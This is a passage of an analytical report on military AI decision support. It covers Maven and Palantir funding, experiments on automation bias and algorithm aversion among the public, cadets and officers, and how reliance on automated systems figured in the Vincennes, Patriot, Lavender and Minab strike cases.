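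Operating money was short, and the evidence comes from Congress as well as from a vendor. The Senate Appropriations Committee put $1.7 billion in its 2027 bill for an expected fuel shortfall, and wrote that the pace of operations had added to a growing maintenance backlog. It is much less clear that the shortage hurt AI projects. The number of people using Maven, a large system backed by the department's leadership, roughly doubled between January and September 2026, while the services were cutting training. Smaller suppliers that depend on individual commands may have done worse, which would explain why one of them wanted a protected budget line.

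AI software is cheap compared with the whole readiness budget. The department requested more than $190 billion for readiness in 2027, and the $1.5 billion for Maven is less than 1 per cent of that. But a single headquarters may have to choose between a software subscription and an exercise. If it cancels the exercise to keep the software, its staff lose one of their few chances to learn where the software goes wrong before they use it in a war.

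A budget line that paid only for licences would make this worse, because it would protect the software but leave training open to cuts. Lackey's proposal would be stronger if the protected money also had to cover tests and user training. Even then, Congress would be putting software readiness ahead of the readiness of aircraft and ships, and a command short of fuel might reasonably object.

### The "Funding Palantir" memo

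The department can also fund a supplier that has no budget line. On 4 August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", directing the acquisition office and the comptroller to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through 31 March 2027. The military services then had to look for ways to fund the work from April 2027 to December 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reported that the memo named neither the products nor the accounts the money would come from.

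Feinberg's stated reason was that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors to understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. This is decision support for managers in industry, separate from Maven's work on targets. It may be worth the money during a munitions shortage. An unnamed official called the memo "standard practice" and said the department routinely issued similar ones for other companies, but declined to give an example.

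The department has not named a source for this large sum. It comes to about $30 million a month, and the total is close to what the department planned to spend on the whole Mission Command Applications line in fiscal 2026. Much of the money probably has to come from programmes that already had a use for it, because the period spans two fiscal years and the second began under a continuing resolution. Until the department names those programmes, Congress cannot judge whether Palantir's software is worth more than what it replaced.

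## Over-trust and under-trust in experiments

More accurate software leads to better decisions only if its users accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers can seldom tell from real operations how often users do this, but in an experiment they know the right answer and can plant wrong advice. Research on automation bias grew out of aviation and medicine, but since 2023 researchers have also run experiments with soldiers, cadets and senior officers. In some of these experiments the participants trusted AI less than a human adviser, or ignored it, so the results do not show that military people generally trust AI too much.

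### How over-trust arises

Automation bias usually starts when people check less. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who defined the bias as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition covers both errors of omission, in which people overlook something the software did not flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice.

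Researchers can directly measure how much people check an AI's advice. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose job applicants with an AI's help. It recorded how long they spent on the underlying information, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. People varied a lot. The 28 participants given no special instructions spent an average of 234 seconds on one level of the information, with a standard deviation of 185 seconds.

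The same tool can prevent some errors and cause others. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which medical students used software that alerts clinicians to prescribing errors. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors, but the students also missed errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking an accurate system rarely turns up an error. If each check takes five minutes, an analyst finds an error every 50 minutes on average when one entry in ten is wrong, but it takes more than eight hours when one in 100 is wrong. It is therefore reasonable to check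 a more accurate system less, and this becomes automation bias only when people check less than the remaining errors warrant.

A more accurate system can still be safer when its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that one system is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and its users catch half of the errors, while a better one is wrong in 2 per cent and its users catch only a tenth. The uncaught errors are 10 per cent of cases with the worse system and 1.8 per cent with the better one. But if the better system is used on unfamiliar terrain and is wrong in 20 per cent of cases there, users who still catch only a tenth of its errors will miss errors in 18 per cent of cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical version of this problem, in which a usually reliable program confidently reports a low risk of cancer in an unfamiliar case, and a busy clinician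 stops looking for alternatives.

The evidence on time pressure and workload is less consistent. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a review that found automation bias to be especially strong under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases. All three conditions apply to a search for a few launchers among many vehicles. But in the prescribing experiment, interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference, although the researchers had expected them to.

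People's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether their decisions are right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found that physicians showed significant automation bias when a large language model gave them wrong advice. These findings may matter for officers who query Maven's data through a language model, though no one has published a comparable experiment with them.

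### The aircraft task in nine countries

The largest experiment in a military setting used members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults.

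Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

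After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and respondents could change theirs. In about one round in nine there was no advice, and the first answer stood. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and respondents read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

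Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by how much they knew about it, had heard about it and had used it. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

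The curve is suggestive, but it measures how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer after bad advice. The researchers also could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score. This is sensible, because people who are worse at a task can gain more from advice. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised it by only 1.7 points on average, and had most effect on those who already trusted AI. Telling sceptics that a system has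 passed its tests may therefore do little to change how they use it.

### The West Point study

Horowitz and Kahn argued that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that they would probably do it much as the public would. With Laura Resnick Samotin of the United States Military Academy at West Point, they tested this in May 2025 by giving the same task to cadets there. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. Of these, 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

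Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended, and as algorithm aversion when someone did not switch to a right answer it had recommended.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
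| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice describe the same behaviour, but one is a share of all trials and the other is a share of the trials in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of the trials. Dividing the public's 143 errors by half of 1,592 gives 18 per cent, and dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives just under 8 per cent. The adjusted rates are close to these. They come from a statistical model that covers 870 trials with wrong advice and allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. A commander who wants to know how often staff will accept the software's mistakes needs the rate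 among trials with wrong advice.

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 errors.

The public's errors may not all be over-trust. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public sample 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. A person who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively. But a gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

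The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the trials, then rejecting correct advice in 45 per cent of all trials means that respondents rejected about 90 per cent of the correct advice. That seems implausibly high, probably because the analysis includes trials in which the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer. Respondents who were already right had no reason to switch, but would still count as rejecting correct advice. The number of trials supports this explanation. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each and had an AI adviser in 45 per cent of them, which comes to about 1,580 trials, almost exactly the number analysed. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519.

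Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If the measure also counts people who agreed with the AI, it is weak evidence of how common algorithm aversion is. The finding about wrong advice is more secure. Including trials in which both the person and the AI were wrong would make both groups' rates too low, especially the public's, because the public probably made more mistakes in their first answers.

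The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public sample made no clear distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a better-tested adviser. But the cadets were relying on a description, without any measure of the adviser's accuracy. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong whatever the description said, and respondents received no feedback from which they could have learned this.

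It is not clear why the cadets did better. They scored 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the public, and West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. Training could therefore be the reason, but AI background had no detectable effect in the statistical model after accounting for which group a person was in. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study. West Point also selects its students carefully, and future officers may have taken a military task more seriously. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

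The study has other limits. Cadets in their early twenties are not commanders, and choosing quickly between two labels is much simpler than approving a strike. Chatbots came into wide use in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this changed the average person's understanding much, but a new public sample would have settled the question. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because respondents never had a chance to correct something the AI had missed. They also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, whereas Maven draws its yellow boxes on the image first, so its users may never form an independent view.

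### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers used a replica of a military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

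This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. Shereshevsky, a specialist in the law of war, points out that legal scholars often repeat the assumption without testing it. However, comparing trust in two sources does not show whether either level of trust was right. If the information was too weak to justify a strike, the people who held back because it came from a computer made the better decision. Soldiers could also prefer human advice on average and still miss many of the software's mistakes. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so no one's life depended on participants' decisions, and they did not have hundreds of other targets waiting.

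In an Australian experiment, the software's advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) showed each of 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainee, acting as the gunner of a remote weapon, decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an object detector, which were correct in some clips and wrong in others.

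Trainees' decisions often depended on what the stranger was carrying. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when he held a camera, by shooting him, than when he held a rifle. Correct labels did not significantly reduce these mistakes, and wrong labels did not significantly increase them. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and may have dismissed the labels because the briefing warned that some could be wrong. With only 81 people, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect from the labels.

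The trainees could see the person for themselves, which probably explains much of the difference from studies that found automation bias. An analyst who receives a ranked list based on thousands of intercepted calls cannot see the people concerned. Wood and colleagues' warning against generalising from one kind of military AI to another also applies to these experiments.

### What senior officers say they trust

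Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied higher-ranking officers, but he asked about their attitudes instead of testing their decisions. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students are the pool from which the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, and each judged nine scenarios, producing more than 800 ratings (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*).

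Each scenario described a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how much control people had over it, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale. Lushenko (2026) converts these ratings to a range from 0 to 1 in *AI, trust, and the war room*. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate each one's effect on trust separately.

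Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 when deaths were highest. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the system and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted a technology more if it was subject to national or international regulation. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no clear difference.

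These officers did not trust AI automatically, but the survey is weak evidence of how they would treat AI advice. Lushenko presents the results as being about strategic decisions, although the scenarios concern an Army technology used for tasks such as strikes, protection and gathering intelligence. Officers also read how precise the system was and how many people had died, which they would seldom know when deciding. Stated trust may not predict use either. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI technologies they do not trust.

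In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. This contrasts with the caution of the West Point cadets. The two groups may differ, or cadets may be more relaxed about AI in a questionnaire than when judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

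### When a pair does worse than the system alone

Over-trust and under-trust can cancel out the benefit of pairing a person with an AI system. Lushenko cites research finding that people and AI together produce worse results than the better of the two would alone.

An analyst has to say whether each of 1,000 vehicles is a launcher. The analyst alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the system is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The analyst answers first and then sees the system's answer. When the two disagree, the analyst accepts half of the system's correct corrections and 18 per cent of its wrong ones. (The 18 per cent is close to the public's rate in the aircraft task.)

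| Analyst's first answer | System's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 65.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 875.6 |

The pair is right 87.6 per cent of the time, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the system alone. An ideal analyst, who accepted every correct correction and no wrong ones, would reach 98 per cent. In general,

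accuracy of the pair = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*)*s* − *bp*(1 − *s*)

where *p* is the analyst's accuracy, *s* is the system's accuracy, *a* is the share of correct corrections the analyst accepts and *b* is the share of wrong ones. With the figures above, this gives 0.80 + 0.09 − 0.0144 = 0.8756.

Most of the loss in this example comes from under-trust. The analyst rejects 90 correct corrections and accepts about 14 wrong ones. Even if the analyst accepted no wrong corrections, the pair would reach only 89 per cent. Without getting better at spotting the system's errors, the analyst would have to accept about 64 per cent of its correct corrections for the pair to outperform the system alone. These figures count all errors equally, though, and a false target that leads to a strike on civilians may be far worse than a missed launcher.

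They also do not show that the analyst should leave the decision to the system. If the system is used on unfamiliar terrain and its accuracy falls to 70 per cent, while the analyst's accuracy and habits stay the same, the pair is right 82.7 per cent of the time. An analyst who slightly reduces accuracy in the conditions the system was tested for can therefore prevent many errors in other conditions.

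The result also depends on whether the analyst and the system make the same mistakes. They may well do so if both are looking at the same blurred image or if the enemy has built a convincing decoy. If *c* is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the formula becomes

accuracy of the pair = *p* + *a*(1 − *p* − *c*) − *b*(1 − *s* − *c*)

If the errors are independent, *c* is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. The next table changes only *c*.

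| Both wrong | Pair | System alone | Ideal analyst with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2% | 90% | 100% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 87.6% | 90% | 98% |
| 8% | 85.6% | 90% | 92% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 90% | 90% |

If both are wrong in 10 per cent of all cases, the analyst is wrong every time the system is, so even an ideal analyst could not improve on the system. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When errors are independent, the analyst and the system are wrong in 2.7 per cent of the cases in which they agree. If both are wrong in 8 per cent of all cases, that figure rises to 9.3 per cent, and no disagreement prompts the analyst to check those cases again.

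## Reliance on automated judgement in real operations

After a mistake, investigators have to work out what the software displayed, what its users noticed and what their orders encouraged them to do. Official inquiries established much of this for two accidents, in 1988 and 2003. The systems involved followed hand-written rules instead of learning from examples, but their crews, like Maven's users, had to decide how far to trust what the screen showed. Much less is public about Israel's targeting software in Gaza or Maven in the war with Iran, although people often cite both as proof that soldiers obey AI.

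### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and helped the crew aim missiles at them. It also recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare what the consoles had displayed with what the crew remembered.

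According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system's data was accurate. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But early in the flight, a separate readout briefly showed a military code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield that the airliner had just left. The readout did not follow moving aircraft automatically, and its operator had pointed it at the area around the airfield.

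The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Minutes later, a crew member who relayed tracking data to the officers reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. The air-defence officer passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own console. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the large display he was watching could not show altitude in real time. He had held his fire once, when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He now had less than a minute to decide, and within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, he decided to fire.

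The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' use of the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis did show the correct altitude, and the crew acted on a wrong one, but there is no sign that anyone read the correct figure and distrusted it. The crew trusted each other's spoken reports, which the air-defence officer testified he "had no reason to doubt".

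The crew's orders made such a mistake more likely. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in 1987, the United States told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before they fired. Intelligence reports had also warned of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Before the crew called the aircraft an F-14, they had labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe thought they would probably have shot it down under that label too. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in one week that month, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been five months earlier. An aircraft that left a military airfield during a gunfight and ignored repeated warnings was more suspicious than most, but the default label meant that the crew would assume even an airliner was hostile until it was shown to be harmless.

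The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Both defended Rogers's decision, given what his crew had told him. Crist had censured the air-defence officer, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the censure withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci also promised changes to the displays.

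Nobody has established why the crew reported a descent. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misread evidence that does not fit what they expect. Another possibility is that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

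### Patriot and Ding's argument about software

In 1988 Time reported that the leaked findings on the Vincennes blamed the sailors rather than their machines. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks such accounts start too late. His *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accident back to the 1970s, when RCA was designing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to work this out themselves during combat from altitudes at different moments.

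Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence, so users first try the system when it is too late to change much. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software specification in one meeting of a few hours. Before the accident, auditors had also begun to question the tests of Aegis, which were so predictable that crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the next threat. By Ding's count, the official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

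The inquiry offers some support for Ding, because Crowe recommended considering an "ascending" or "descending" indicator on the large display. This would have put the missing fact on a screen that Rogers was already using. But the correct altitude was also on the console that the air-defence officer did not check, and a better design could not guarantee that he would look.

The Patriot air-defence system provides stronger evidence for Ding's argument. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar's battery with a missile. Another battery then shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. These were three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

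In these shootdowns, the Patriot system's output was wrong. Its friend-or-foe identification performed poorly, and when several Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create false tracks of ballistic missiles. These false tracks probably contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The crews were fairly inexperienced and relied too heavily on the automated output. Britain's inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

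The army had sent Patriot to war with known faults. Its trouble with identification had appeared in exercises, and a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but nobody had corrected that fault or included it in the crews' training. The crews showed automation bias, but they could hardly have judged how far to trust the system without knowing about its faults.

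The board wanted operators to have more control over firing. Ding doubts this would have helped much, since even experienced crews had little time and little other information. An army research project that began by studying the operators' vigilance also ended up emphasising how the system had been developed. It is unclear how many of the errors a better-trained crew would have caught in the minute available.

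Ding contrasts his explanation with two older theories, one that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another, and the other that well-trained organisations can prevent them. Neither explains why the army left known faults in place. His evidence that a different method works is weaker, and comes mainly from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force team that had developed its scheduling software with users fixed an overload within 12 hours. Ding admits that this was a single mission with lower stakes. Maven's developers worked with soldiers in much the way he recommends, which may have given the soldiers better displays, but those displays can still show out-of-date records.

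### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army has used two AI decision-support systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends targets such as buildings, and Lavender searches large databases for suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a person Lavender had marked. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

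Later reporting shifted attention from the analysts to their commanders. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin and judge that the early accounts of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They make this point briefly and without setting out the evidence, so it should not count as a refutation of the officers' accounts.

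The difference matters because it changes what would have prevented mistakes. More time might have helped if the problem was that analysts had only 20 seconds, but it might have changed little if the problem was that commanders accepted a low level of confidence. Suppose software gives 1,000 men a score of 80 per cent, the scores are well calibrated, and analysts are ordered to treat 80 per cent as enough. About 200 of the men are not combatants. An analyst who approves all 1,000 trusts the software as much as its accuracy justifies, and may have no other evidence to tell the 200 from the rest. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent would cut wrong names to about 50 in every 1,000 with that score. It would also produce a shorter list, which a commander who wants more targets may not accept.

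Both problems may have existed at once, and practice may have varied between units. Outsiders would need the army's thresholds, error rates and logs to tell how much each problem contributed.

### Maven and the pace of the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test so far. The next table covers only the American campaign's targets. The first and last totals are Central Command figures reported by Vision of Humanity. The middle total comes from Washington Post reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

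| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | 458 |
| 9 April | Over 13,000 | 317 |

(O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, dates the 13,000 to the end of the first month, which would make the average higher.)

On the first day, American forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average, or about 42 an hour, far below the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders had hoped for. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets long before, so the average does not show how long a person had to check each one.

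Sources differ on what Maven contributed. People familiar with the planning told the Post that it suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Klare (2026) cites senior officials in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* who said Maven helped identify the top targets and choose the weapons. But Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites already on its lists. These accounts could all be true if Maven ranked fixed sites that people had chosen years earlier.

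Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that view. If he is right, Maven also added to the workload of the people reviewing targets, regardless of how it handled any individual target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, though the war was not over. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A headquarters that measures its success by the number of targets it hits has a reason to keep reviews short.

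### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile, probably an American Tomahawk, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to 182, and most of the dead were children.

The school was on an American target list. Its building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it soon had its own entrances. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the list described the building as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot nearby, but did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

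Officials should have had several chances to notice. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database in which every potential target has a number and an office responsible for updating its entry. Military lawyers review proposed targets, and a senior commander, usually of three-star rank, approves them. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would also recheck a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. However, three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have had a fresh review because the campaign was so fast and large.

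The evidence for outdated intelligence is strong. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to it within two weeks, and the satellite images are consistent with it. The evidence that people missed or ignored warnings is weaker but specific. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes faults in the intelligence databases and a delayed move to a new database.

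There is much less evidence that reliance on AI caused the strike. O'Connor lists it among the causes in press reports that cite American officials, but does not say what the software did or who relied on it. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not been on a list before Maven was involved. GZERO Media cautions that people blame AI even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. Albergotti argues that humans were to blame and that AI would probably not have made this mistake. The evidence does not establish this either, because software could have detected the new walls only if someone had run it on recent images, and his sources did not know whether anyone had.

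Palantir declined to comment in March. By September it said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That defence is narrow because the department has not released the evidence that would confirm or refute it. Maven's logs should allow investigators to learn whether it ranked the school as a target, whether users could see the entry's age and the note about the school, and how long they looked. It would be automation bias if Maven ranked an old entry highly without a warning and reviewers took the rank as a sign that the entry was sound. If they would have approved the same entry from a paper list, the main failure was in the intelligence.

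The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official later said the department had delayed releasing them because it needed to look further, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (Egypt Independent). In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over its report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

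### When a careful check still fails

All four cases had a person in a position to stop the mistake, but the information that person needed was different each time.

| Case | What could have revealed the mistake | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The altitude on a nearby console | Less than a minute, a gun battle and trusted colleagues who reported a descent |
| Patriot | Knowledge of the faults that testers had found | Training that left them out, and about a minute to decide |
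| Lavender | Evidence independent of the software's score | Disputed: a very short check, a low threshold or both |
| Minab | A recent satellite image or an internet search | Probably an old entry that nobody had properly reviewed |

The Minab entry had been wrong for about ten years and a review could have corrected it at any time, so the case differs from the usual one of an operator with seconds to decide. Pace probably mattered because so many entries needed review at once. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies how the military already works.

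Individuals made mistakes too, such as the air-defence officer on the Vincennes, who could have checked his console. But an organisation can set a pace at which even careful and unbiased reviewers will miss errors. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to compare old and new images of a site and search for public information about it, and a headquarters has 20 analysts who each work 12 hours a day. They can properly check 480 targets a day. If their commander orders 1,000, they must either leave 520 unchecked or spend only about 14 minutes on each. Telling them to be more sceptical of the software would not give them more time. The headquarters would need 42 analysts to check all 1,000 properly, or the commander would have to order fewer strikes.

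## AI advice in strategy and acquisition planning

Plans to put budget data into Maven suggest that AI advice is also being used for slower decisions, such as which weapon to fund, which strategy to follow and whether to escalate a crisis. Officials have months to check this advice but often have nothing to check it against.

If an AI system identifies a vehicle as a launcher, a drone can show within hours whether it was right. Advice to buy a new American weapon takes far longer to check, because the weapon takes an average of 12 years to arrive. By then, the model that recommended it will have been replaced many times by its supplier. Even then, officials see only the result of the plan they chose, so if the weapon is late, they can't tell whether another plan would have been faster.

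Large programmes are also rare. By the rule of thumb for detectors, 30 independent decisions without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 10 per cent. A ministry that started three large programmes a year would need ten years to make those decisions and about 12 more to see how the last ones turned out.

Experts may disagree about the right answer to a strategic question even after the event, so there is no measure of a model's accuracy to show users how much to rely on it. Researchers instead test whether the model uses all the evidence, gives the same answer when asked twice and ignores changes that shouldn't matter. These tests can identify poor advisers, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

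### One missile, 31 professionals and eight AI models

*Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, is a rare direct comparison of human and AI planning. It tested whether AI could reduce the human biases that contribute to late and expensive weapons.

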